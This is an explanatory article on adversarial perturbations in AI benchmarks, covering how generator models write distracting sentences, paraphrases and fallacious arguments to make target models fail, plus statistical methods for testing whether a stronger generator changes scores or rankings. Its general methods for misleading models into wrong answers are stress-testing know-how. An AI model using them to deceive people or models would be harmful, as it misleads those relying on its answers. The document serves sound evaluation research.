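# When a Benchmark's Adversarial Perturbations Need a Stronger Generator

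## How models write the perturbations in a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks also contain altered copies of their questions. A perturbation is a change to a test input that should leave the correct answer or behaviour the same. It is adversarial if someone writes or selects it to make the tested model fail. The gap between a model's scores on the original and altered questions measures robustness, meaning how little the model's success depends on the exact form of the question.

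Writing thousands of altered questions by hand is slow and expensive, so benchmark makers often have a language model, called the generator, write them. The model under test is called the target model. A benchmark's perturbations stay the same after publication, while AI companies keep releasing more capable target models.

### One question from start to finish

In an invented multiple-choice example, the question is "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" and the options are oxygen, nitrogen (the correct answer), carbon dioxide and argon. The benchmark maker sends the generator the question, one wrong option (oxygen) and an instruction to write a single sentence that fits the topic and makes the wrong option more tempting, without naming that option or contradicting the correct answer. The generator returns "At the cruising height of an airliner, a person without a mask loses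 consciousness within minutes." The perturbed question is this sentence followed by the original question. The sentence is true but has no bearing on which gas is most abundant.

Next, a person or a model acts as a filter, comparing the two versions to check that the perturbed item's stated answer is still correct. Here nitrogen is still correct, so the item passes. If the generator had written "Consider only the gases that the human body consumes," the correct answer would have become oxygen, and the filter would need to reject the item. Otherwise, a target that correctly answered oxygen would be marked wrong.

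The target then receives the perturbed question. Suppose it writes a paragraph about breathing and altitude and chooses oxygen. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, compares that choice with the stored answer and marks it wrong. If the target chose nitrogen on the original question, the item counts toward the drop in its score.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, ran a process very close to this one and published their prompts. They used one prompt to generate the distracting sentence, a second to have a model act as a linguistics expert and judge whether the additions would alter the answer, a third to have the target reason step by step, and a fourth to extract the option it finally chose. In one of their items, the question is how drinking coffee affects your growth, and the stored answer is that it does not. Before the question, the generator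 added a sentence about studies suggesting that too much caffeine in adolescence may reduce bone density and so affect growth. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, then chose the option that coffee will prevent you from growing taller. The item passed the filter, though a careful reader could object that the added sentence is relevant, since it is evidence for a wrong answer.

Answers picked from a list are easy to judge, but free-form answers are usually judged by a model, whose mistakes affect the score. In *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), Grok 4.3 graded about 45,000 answers to graduate economics problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 2,750 of them. The two models agreed on 97.6% of the regraded answers. The study found a drop of about 12 percentage points, which a 2.4% disagreement between judges is unlikely to have produced.

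### Rewording, distracting and arguing

The airliner sentence adds distracting material. A generator can instead reword the question ("Of the gases in the air around us, which is the most plentiful?") or argue for a wrong answer ("It must be oxygen: every land animal breathes it and every fire burns it, so the air has to consist mostly of oxygen"). The three kinds of perturbation differ in how much freedom they leave the writer.

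A paraphrase must preserve the original request exactly, and the filter rejects any that doesn't, so two competent generators will tend to produce similar sentences. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase factual and mathematical questions. They discarded near-copies, then any paraphrase that failed either of two checks. In one, a model judged whether both versions requested the same information. The other used a smaller model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another. Human annotators agreed that the surviving pairs were equivalent 92 to 98% of the time. Across 13 targets, average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5%, but for some targets up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, in both directions. Faghih and colleagues distinguish their paraphrases from adversarial perturbations because nobody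 designed the paraphrases to cause failure.

Rewording can cause more errors when it is meant to. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a paraphrase generator trained to find equivalent wordings that make a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer wrongly. Its paraphrases also caused errors in larger models and on question sets it wasn't trained on. The larger models erred less often on any single paraphrase, but worst-case failures remained. So a generator's skill can make some difference even in paraphrasing, but this generator gained its skill by training against a model's errors, not by being a newer general-purpose model given an ordinary request to paraphrase.

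The filter is much less strict for distracting material. The added text can be about anything, as long as the correct answer stays the same. A strong generator can identify a likely mistake and add a true sentence that leads towards it, while a weak one adds padding. Akimitsu's benchmark pairs each of sixty problems with a version containing an irrelevant passage, typically only 37 words long. The passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 targets did worse with it.

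Huang and colleagues compared several ways of altering the same questions. Their seven target models averaged 0.843 on the originals. Rewriting each question at ten times its length lowered the average to 0.757, and adding neutral background and examples lowered it to 0.774. Adding sentences that hinted at a particular wrong option lowered it to 0.323. The hints alone don't account for all of that last drop, because the method also involved trying many additions and building on the ones that made a tested model fail.

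An argument for a wrong answer requires the most work from the generator, which has to find or invent evidence and connect it to the false conclusion in a way that still seems plausible on a second reading. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, LoFa, from such arguments. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, invented plausible false facts. Ten writer agents then combined these with true facts from Wikipedia, each using a different logical fallacy. An annotator agent sent back any argument that did not contain its assigned fallacy. The result was 19,492 arguments on 1,952 questions.

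The target first answers the plain question, and the test stops if the answer is wrong. The target then sees the false claim without any argument, and the test stops if it gives in. Otherwise, it sees up to three rounds of arguments, with the original question repeated after each. On one of the four question sets, Llama-3.1-8B avoided the wrong answer through all three rounds in about 45% of the remaining cases and DeepSeek-V3 in about 90%. The target had already resisted the bare claim in all of these cases, so the failures come from the arguments or from the pressure of hearing three in a row.

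In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to argue for wrong options on multiple-choice questions, then showed the arguments to target models that had just answered correctly. When targets saw arguments they had written themselves, without being told so, they abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Pooling the arguments of different models and keeping the most effective one for each question raised the flip rate by up to 23.6 points. The text of the argument clearly affects how often targets flip, but the identity of the target explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates and the identity of the writer only 12.0%. Part of the 23.6-point increase also comes from selecting the arguments after seeing which ones worked, which would raise the flip rate even if all the writers were equally good.

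### From human writers to model writers

People wrote adversarial examples before models did. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write statements that a model would misclassify as following from a passage, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, according to Facebook AI's *Introducing a new, large-scale dynamic dataset* (2020), "Socrates is a man, and men are mortal" implies that Socrates is mortal but leaves open whether he is a philosopher. The writers saw the model's prediction immediately and kept trying until it failed or they ran out of attempts. Other people then checked the labels of the examples that had fooled it. The first of three rounds used Google's BERT, and the other two used stronger models from the RoBERTa family. Dynabench, a platform announced in Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), extended the method to four language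 tasks, with a new round planned for when newer models could handle most of the old examples. Meanwhile, language models were taking over the writing. In *SWAG* (2018), a set of questions about what happens next in a described scene, a language model wrote the wrong endings. *Models in the Loop* (2021) gave crowdworkers a model's draft questions to start from. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) cited work by Perez and colleagues in which models generated whole evaluations.

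In papers from this period, a "stronger adversary" usually means a stronger adversary model, which is a model whose failures select or shape the test items, whoever writes them. Nie and colleagues also use "adversary" for the human writer. In Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues' *Beat the AI* (2020), crowdworkers wrote all the reading-comprehension questions, against three successively stronger models. They beat the weakest model 59.4% of the time and the strongest 44.0%, and the questions that beat the stronger models were also harder for people.

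An adversary model can make a test set harder without anyone writing new questions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained simple classifiers on an adversary model's internal representations and removed the questions those classifiers got right from existing test sets. They repeated this with 18 adversary models. On one set, most models had scored between 80 and 90%, but after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries, none scored above 45%. Filtering with stronger adversaries also reshuffled the models' ranking.

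We can't assume this result holds for generators. Filtering makes a test harder almost by construction, because it removes the items the adversary model answers easily, and a stronger adversary tends to answer more items easily. Using a stronger generator has no such built-in effect. A generator has to write misleading text, and being good at answering questions may or may not help it do that.

An early experiment in *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) separated the two roles by keeping BERT-Large as the model that selected wrong endings and changing the model that wrote them. With SWAG's older generator, BERT-Large's accuracy settled at about 75% however long the selection ran. With text from OpenAI's first GPT, it fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Zellers and colleagues concluded that benchmarks should evolve along with the best available generators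 and selecting models. But their task benefits from a stronger generator more than most, because the wrong endings had to pass for human prose. The older generator could not write fluently enough for that, but any later language model can.

Some recent pipelines use both a generator and an adversary model. In *Breaking Focus*, the generator is a "proxy model" that writes the distractions, and the adversary model is a "victim model" whose failures guide the search. An upgrade to "the model" in such a pipeline could mean either.

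### When the targets overtake the generator

It is already common for the generator to be weaker than the models it helps to test. For *FLUKE*, a set of small linguistic changes to existing test items, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the changes and people check them. For most types of change, 70 to 90% of the items remained after the first check. The models tested included GPT-5, a later and more capable model from the same company. Old perturbations also stay in use. *Seirênes* (2026) presents a method for training models to resist distraction and tests it partly on earlier sets of questions containing distractors.

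If the generator is now weaker than the targets, some kinds of published conclusions may hold up better than others. A level conclusion is about the size of a score or of a drop in score, such as the 12.3 points in Akimitsu's experiment, while a ranking conclusion is about the order of the targets. Harder perturbations might lower every target's score by the same amount, which would overturn the level conclusion but not the ranking. They might also lower some targets' scores more than others, which could also change their order. A generator swap tests this directly by having a newer generator rewrite the perturbations while everything else stays fixed. The result helps determine whether the benchmark needs a refresh, in which newly generated perturbations replace the published ones.

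Benchmarks also become unreliable for reasons unrelated to the generator's ability. Test items leak into training data, and a model can then score well from memory, which is why Akimitsu withholds the sixty problems from the public. Answers also become outdated as facts change. For example, *Breaking Focus* lists Gerald Ford as the most recent US president who was not *Time* magazine's Person of the Year, an answer that will be wrong as soon as a later president leaves office without the title. The old generator can write replacements for leaked perturbations, and updating the answer key fixes outdated answers.

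## Testing whether a new generator changes the results

Let S(m,G) be the score of target model m on the perturbations that generator G wrote, and let S₀(m) be its score on the original questions. The drop is

D(m,G) = S₀(m) − S(m,G).

A target that answers 82% of the original questions correctly and 70% of the perturbed ones has a drop of 12 percentage points. The original questions don't depend on the generator, so if a new generator lowers the target's score on the perturbed questions by four points, the drop grows by four points. Ranking targets by perturbed score can still give a different order from ranking them by drop, because targets differ in S₀, their score on the original questions.

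### Four kinds of conclusion

Researchers use these numbers to support four kinds of conclusion. Two are the level and ranking conclusions described earlier. A third, simpler conclusion is that an effect exists, meaning that the perturbations lower scores and D(m,G) is above zero. The fourth kind compares conditions, such as two types of perturbation. For example, a paper might claim that arguments for a wrong answer lower scores more than distracting sentences do.

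A new generator can overturn one of these conclusions but not others. The scores below are invented, and the last three columns show different possible results of switching generators.

| Target | Original questions | Old generator | New: harder for all | New: harder for some | New: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 68 | 71 | 90 |
| B | 84 | 72 | 62 | 73 | 84 |
| C | 80 | 66 | 56 | 72 | 80 |

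If the new perturbations are harder for every target, each target's score drops by ten more points. The published figures are then wrong, but the effect and the ranking remain. If the perturbations are harder for some targets and easier for others, the average score stays at 72 and the average drop doesn't change, but the best target becomes the worst. If the perturbations are harmless, the ranking stays the same but scores no longer drop.

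Comparisons between conditions can change even when overall scores stay the same. Suppose that with the old generator, distracting sentences lower every target's score by 8 points and arguments lower it by 16, while with the new one both lower it by 12. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, every target's overall score stays the same, but arguments no longer lower scores more than distracting sentences do. If the new generator had instead added five points to both drops, the difference between them would be the same, but the old figures for both drops would be wrong.

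Similar splits appear in real comparisons of original and perturbed questions. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, one did better and five stayed about the same. The models' ranking hardly changed, with Kendall's tau (the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) above 0.9 on every benchmark.

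In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the drop in scores was more consistent than the ranking of models. Typos, spacing errors and similar changes to words lowered the scores of all eight main target models, by 6.5 to 9.4 points on average across six benchmarks, though these figures use the most damaging perturbation in the group and a typical one does less. But among six open-weight models, a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Whether scores drop at all can also depend on the target. Paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered GPT-5's scores by up to 5.7 points on average but barely affected two Llama 3.1 models.

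*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven models as judges that had to tell a correct answer from a flawed one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-4o as the writer of the flawed answers, the judges' ranking mostly stayed the same, but for answers whose flaw was an omission, the rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.25. That could easily be noise, since there were 50 such items and the judges' scores on the new version were within 10 points of each other.

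### Running the swap

In a swap, the new generator receives exactly the same prompt as the old one. For the earlier question about the Earth's atmosphere, it might replace the airliner sentence with "Breathing animals, burning wood and rusting iron all draw on the same gas in the air." The full procedure is:

1. Take a set of source items from the benchmark, with their existing perturbations.
2. Give the new generator the same items and the same instructions.
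3. Put both sets of perturbations through the same filter, and keep the items for which both versions pass.
4. Have the same targets answer both versions, with the same settings.
5. Score all the answers with the same judge.
6. Compare the results item by item.

If the pipeline also has an adversary model that selects the perturbations, that model stays the same too. *RankJudge* (2026), which benchmarks models as judges of conversations, follows this design closely. It replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator and kept the source documents, the prompts, the three quality checks and the panel of 21 tested models. Of 150 new candidate items, 131 passed the checks.

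Step 3 matters because a filter may reject more of one generator's work than the other's. If most of the rejected items come from difficult questions, the remaining set is easier and scores rise for a reason unrelated to the perturbations. Scores can also differ because the two sets come from different source material. *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of epidemiology questions, used a stronger generator to write new items from 50 articles per subset and compared the results with scores on the full benchmark. The models' ranking mostly held, but any change in average score could come from the generator or from the choice of articles.

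Testing the same target models again can be hard when companies withdraw old versions. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, first evaluated a September 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. That version was no longer accessible by the time a second generator was tried, so the paper reports results for a December version on both sets of questions. Comparing the December model's scores on the new questions with the September model's scores on the old ones would have mixed the effect of changing the generator with the effect of changing the model.

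Changing the judge can also shift scores in a way that looks like an effect of the new generator. In *WorldCast* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, three judge models scored the same outputs. GLM-5.3-Flash gave higher scores and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave lower ones, though the order of the tested models stayed largely the same. Changing a simple scoring program can also shift scores. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

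Software faults can make results look unchanged when they aren't. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that one of their perturbations never reached the prompts their scoring program used for two benchmarks, so every "perturbed" question there was identical to the original. While fixing this, they introduced another fault that made the measured effect of some perturbations exactly zero. Either fault could make a new generator look interchangeable with the old one. Before concluding that the new generator changed nothing, researchers should check the exact text each target received and a sample of the scored answers.

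### Measuring the noise first

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, controlled by a number called the seed, so even the old generator would rarely write the same sentence twice. Part of any difference between the old and new versions therefore comes from this randomness. To measure that part, researchers can have the old generator rewrite the perturbations under several new seeds before they try the new generator. The variation among these versions is the noise baseline.

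*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this step to measuring one object twice to learn a ruler's precision. Its researchers varied a model's training seed, which is a different source of noise, but their result is a useful warning because retraining with a new seed moved scores about twice as much as the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from the benchmark's size.

Suppose the old generator produces five versions, and one target's scores on them have a standard deviation of 1 point. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which studies tests of a method for interpreting models' internal activity, gives a formula for how far two single runs must differ before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. With five seeds, the threshold at the 95% level is about 3.93 standard deviations, so the target's score under the new generator would have to differ from a single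 old score by about 3.9 points. This is well above the familiar two standard deviations because both scores are noisy and five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Comparing the new score with the average of the five old ones lowers the threshold to about 3.0 points. Both figures assume that the new generator's output varies as much as the old one's.

Noise also tends to be larger in parts of a benchmark than in the whole. *WorldCast* reports that when models repeated the same tasks three times, the standard deviation was at most 0.53 points for overall scores but reached 2.7 in single categories. A claim about one type of perturbation therefore needs a noise baseline measured on that type.

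In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check with ten seeds. Their benchmark, CaFE, tests models that forecast time series such as electricity use or traffic. Its perturbations strengthen patterns already present in the data, for example by multiplying the slope of a trend by a random factor between 1.25 and 3. The researchers kept the source data fixed, redrew the random factors for each seed and compared the model rankings for all 45 pairs of seeds. On the short-forecast suite, with seven models, the mean rank correlation was 0.987. On the medium and long suites, with six models each, the ranking never changed. Across the three suites, the standard deviation of a model's score was at most 2.15% of its mean.

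An average rank correlation of 0.987 means the model rankings barely changed between seeds. With seven models, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.964. If two of the ten seeds had the same swap and the other eight agreed, the average over all pairs of seeds would be 0.987. On one of CaFE's two measures, the models most likely to swap are Toto 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5, whose mean errors of 0.707 and 0.710 differ by less than the typical variation between seeds.

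This is good evidence that CaFE's rankings don't depend on a lucky draw, but it doesn't show whether a stronger generator would change them, because the same fixed program made the perturbations in all ten versions. Reseeding a language model has the same limit, since it measures only how much one generator's output varies. A more capable generator might write kinds of misleading sentences that the old one never produces under any seed.

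### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a target answers 200 questions under both the old and the new perturbations. It gets 140 right (70%) with the old and 132 (66%) with the new.

| | Right with new | Wrong with new |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with old** | 122 | 18 |
| **Wrong with old** | 10 | 50 |

McNemar's test compares the two versions using only the 28 questions whose result changed. If both sets of perturbations were equally hard, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that 28 tosses split 18 to 10 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.185. This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant.

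The outcome depends on how lopsided the changes are. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an example of 20 cases, in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly with a probability of 0.039, so this much smaller experiment gives a significant result.

The best estimate from the 200 questions is a fall of four points. Its standard error is √(28 − 8²/200) / 200, or about 2.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −9.2 to +1.2 points. A fall of eight points fits the data about as well as no change, since each is four points from the estimate, so we can't conclude that the new generator made no difference.

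If the target scored 82% on the original questions, its score dropped 12 points with the old generator and an estimated 16 with the new one. If we take the old drop as given, the interval for the new drop is about 11 to 21 points. We can still safely conclude that perturbations lower this target's score, but the published figure might be badly out of date.

The experiment was also too small to find a four-point change reliably. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the difference that McNemar's test has an 80% chance of detecting. For 200 questions, with the result changing on 14% of them, that difference is 2.8 × √(0.14/200), or 7.4 points. If the true fall were four points, only about a third of experiments like this one would find it significant.

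Ignoring the pairing and treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 200 questions widens the interval to between −13 and +5 points. Across 40 pairs of models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired calculation. Li and colleagues point out that researchers can accidentally lose this advantage if they estimate uncertainty by resampling the original and perturbed results separately.

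The two counts, 18 and 10, are worth reporting alongside the net change, which can hide how many answers changed. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it. In 145 of them, the two had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Rewording can change even more answers. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K as published, but it answered only 38.2% of the problems correctly under every tested wording and 99.2% under at least one. The noise baseline helps here too. If new seeds for the old generator also change about 28 answers, that many changes from the new generator is ordinary.

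### Showing that a difference is small

To claim that a new generator changed nothing important, researchers need an equivalence test, which presumes an important change unless the data rule one out. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), then tests whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise as large as the margin. They do if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

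In the example, the 90% interval runs from −8.3 to +0.3 points. This extends beyond the ±3-point margin, so the equivalence test fails. The experiment established neither a difference nor equivalence, so it is accurate to report the result as inconclusive.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which presents a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compared 12 models across the two languages with a margin of ±10 points. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test. However, the two generators in the worked example would also count as equivalent with a margin of ±10, even though a fall of eight points is quite plausible there.

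The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. For a generator swap, the gaps between the targets' scores are a sensible guide. If the benchmark's main finding is that one model beats another by two points, a margin of five points is too wide.

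Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats the purpose, since some margin is always wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from the data, but treats them only as bounds on what the data exclude. In the worked example, a report would say that the data rule out a fall of more than about 8.3 points, without calling the generators equivalent. Researchers rarely set a margin in advance. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found no margin set in advance for any of them.

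Proving that a difference is small takes many questions. Singh's formula for the number required is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / margin²,

where p is the share of questions on which the result changes. With the example's 14%, it gives 2,164 questions for a margin of ±2 points and 962 for ±3. These numbers are meant to give an 80% chance of success when there is truly no difference, but they are too low. Both one-sided tests have to succeed, so the second term should be 1.282 instead of 0.842. With 2,164 questions the chance of success is only about 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 3,000, or about 1,330 for ±3. With 200 questions, the narrowest margin that offers an 80% chance is about ±7.7 points.

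Adding targets is a poor substitute for adding questions. An unusually misleading new perturbation may fool many targets at once, so their results are not independent. A confidence interval for the average change should therefore come from resampling the source items, keeping all the targets' answers to each item together.

### How much a rank correlation can show

Researchers often summarise a swap with Spearman's rho, the rank correlation between the targets' order under the two generators. For n targets without ties,

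ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places a target moves. Three targets can finish in only six orders. Two completely unrelated rankings would therefore match perfectly one time in six, and even a rho of 1 falls short of the usual standard for significance. With four targets a perfect match happens by chance one time in 24, and with five, one time in 120.

Even with many targets, doing better than chance is a low standard. A much more capable model will usually score higher whatever produced the perturbations, so a high correlation between the two versions of the test may reflect a wide range of ability among the targets. The average accuracies of Lunardi and colleagues' 34 models ranged from 24%, which is no better than guessing, to 87%, so a tau above 0.9 is unsurprising. A tau of 0.9 would also leave about 28 of the 561 possible pairs of models in the opposite order,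 and these are likely to be the closely matched pairs that people use a benchmark to compare.

*IndustrialKnowEval* shows how uncertain rho can be. Its rankings of 12 models under two generators had a rho of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.91. The first and last models stayed the same, but positions in the middle changed. A rho of 0.79 corresponds to a typical move of about two places. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the source texts, so it covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions, but not the possibility that the rankings would have agreed less well for another dozen models.

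*EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of model-built benchmarks, adds two checks that suit a generator swap. The first measures the share of model pairs that both versions of the benchmark rank in the same order. The second tests whether the scores keep their scale, because all the scores can shift, or the gaps between them can narrow, without changing the order.

Researchers can also test directly whether the gap between any two targets that matter has changed. Suppose A led B by three points with the old generator and leads by one with the new one, and the 95% interval for the new lead is −3 to +5 points. The order is the same, so rho is unaffected, but the new results no longer show that A is better than B.

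## What happened when researchers swapped generators

Several teams have replaced the model that wrote their test material and measured the effect. Scores often changed, in one case by an average of 18 points. The broad ranking of the tested models mostly stayed the same, but models with similar scores often switched ranks.

The new generator in these experiments was usually another company's model of roughly similar ability, and some of the material was ordinary test questions with nothing misleading in them. Most of the experiments therefore differ from the case that worries a benchmark maker, in which a much stronger generator rewrites adversarial perturbations.

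### Writing new test questions with another generator

In *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a whole benchmark in which models build the server side of small web applications. GPT-5 wrote the specifications, tests of whether each application works, and attacks on its likely security holes. The pipeline kept an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of the application and failed against a repaired one. Each tested model implements all 40 specifications in 14 programming frameworks.

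The researchers built another 40 specifications using entirely different models. Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the main generator and, along with three other models, supplied the trial solutions used to debug the tests. Fourteen models attempted both sets of specifications, and the rank correlation between their results on the two sets was 0.93 for the share of applications that worked and 0.91 for the share that worked and also withstood the attacks. Overall difficulty changed slightly.

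With 14 models, a correlation of 0.93 means that a model typically moves about one and a half places. A high correlation was also likely because the models differed so much in ability. On an older set of specifications, the share of applications that were both working and secure ranged from 2% to 44% across ten of the models. Since the specifications were new, the experiment can't separate the effect of the generator from that of the questions. But for the pipeline as a whole, it supports the conclusion that a different team of models would have produced a benchmark with much the same ranking.

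Models might do better on tasks they helped write. To check, von Arx and colleagues fitted a line relating scores on the two sets for the six models that had worked on neither. The models that had helped with one set didn't systematically depart from this line, though a line fitted to six points is only a rough estimate.

The same work also shows that scores can change a lot while the ranking stays similar. The older set, BaxBench, has 28 specifications with tests and attacks written by human experts. GPT-5 wrote new tests and attacks for these specifications, and the researchers scored the same applications with both versions. More than twice as many applications proved insecure under GPT-5's attacks as under the experts'. When the prompt reminded models to follow good security practice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced working and secure applications 70% of the time on the experts' version and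 54% on GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored 52% and 48%. Claude stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 18 points to 6. The smaller lead is hard to interpret because GPT-5 was facing attacks it had written.

The researchers also had GPT-5 write the tests and attacks for BaxBench again, using trial solutions in other programming frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by 44% to 43% when the trial solutions were in Python, but Gemini led by 52% to 48% when they were in Go. So rerunning the same generator with one setting changed can reverse the order of two models with close scores. A reversal of this size after a change of generator would therefore be weak evidence that the generator caused it.

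Hussain, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried a clearly stronger generator in *IDP-Bench*, which tests whether models notice that sharing one person's data can expose other people, as when someone posts a group photo. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, wrote the original short scenarios. Eight models then answered nine questions about each scenario, such as who else the data concerns and whether sharing it would be appropriate. For the check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new scenarios. The check also used fewer scenarios, 17 instead of 97, and one wording of each question instead of five.

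The average overall score barely changed, from 74.8% to 73.4%. Hussain and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.93, but the overall scores they print give 0.83:

| Model | Qwen's scenarios | Claude's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.2 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4 | 69.9 |
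| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7 | 45.4 |

All the reordering was among the top four models, which scored within 1.1 points of each other on the original scenarios. Four of the six pairs among these models reversed, and none of the other 22 pairs did. The experiment is too small to show whether the generator caused the reversals. Each model gave only 153 answers in the check, so a score near 85% has a standard error of about 3 points, even if we treat the answers as independent.

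Scores on individual questions changed much more than the overall average. One question is whether sharing the information would be appropriate, and the correct answer is always no. With Qwen's scenarios, the eight models averaged 76.9% on this question and five scored below 77%, which Hussain and colleagues present as one of the main weaknesses they found. With Claude's scenarios, the average was 94.1% and no model scored below 82%. The smallest model rose from 64.9% to 100%, so the reported advantage of larger models on this question mostly disappeared.

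Another question was about what the data would reveal about the other people involved. The lowest score on it was 56% with Qwen's scenarios, but three models scored below 42% with Claude's. Changes in opposite directions therefore partly cancelled out in the overall average. Some of this may come from using a single wording of each question. Still, the check didn't reproduce the finding that most models struggle to judge appropriateness, and the average and rank correlation alone don't show that.

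### Rewriting prompts around fixed requests

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *PatchBench*, keeping the source items and rewriting only the material around them, but they ranked repair methods instead of models. These methods adjust a model's internal activity while it runs so that it refuses dangerous requests it previously answered. A good repair should also work on variations of the request without making the model refuse harmless questions.

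For each dangerous request, Mistral Large wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen were harmful variations, such as paraphrases, translations and misspelled versions. The other ten were harmless prompts that copied the structure of the request or reused its alarming words. The researchers tested four repair methods on four models, with 50 requests per model. They then had GPT-4o write all the related prompts again. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o was a stronger generator than Mistral Large. Neither generator searched for prompts that would defeat a particular repair.

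Averaged over the four models, the order of the methods was the same with both generators:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused: Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Harmless prompts answered: Mistral Large | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 30.4 | 27.0 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| AST | 90.2 | 88.1 | 51.5 | 52.8 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 81.2 | 89.7 | 89.8 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 70.9 | 80.3 | 73.9 |

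The conclusion that the repair has an effect also held. In all 16 combinations of method and model, the repair made the model refuse more harmful prompts and answer fewer harmless ones, whichever generator wrote them. Most of the averages changed by about 2 points or less, but with CAST, models answered 6.4 points fewer of the harmless prompts written by GPT-4o.

The methods' order was less stable on individual models. Two reversals were larger than Canesse and colleagues suggest when they describe the reversals as minor and limited to methods with nearly tied scores. On Gemma 3 4B, AlphaSteer's refusal rate was 7.3 points higher than CAST's on Mistral Large's harmful prompts but 3.0 points lower on GPT-4o's. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST's answer rate was 5.5 points higher than AdaSteer's on Mistral Large's harmless prompts but 9.8 points lower on GPT-4o's.

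Comparing the four methods in pairs, on four models and two measures, gives 48 comparisons. In 12 of them, the methods were less than 5 points apart with Mistral Large's prompts, and the ranking reversed in 5 of those 12 with GPT-4o's prompts. Of the 36 comparisons where the methods were further apart, only 2 reversed.

CAST's scores on harmless prompts fell by about 10 points on both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each score comes from 500 harmless prompts, so sampling error would be unlikely to explain a drop this large if the prompts were fully independent. But they come in groups of ten around the same request, and the researchers didn't have Mistral Large write a second set to measure the noise. The drop may come from the threshold a prompt must pass before CAST steps in. The researchers tuned that threshold on prompts of these same kinds, and one that suits Mistral Large's wording may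 suit GPT-4o's less well.

### Harmless edits and planted mistakes

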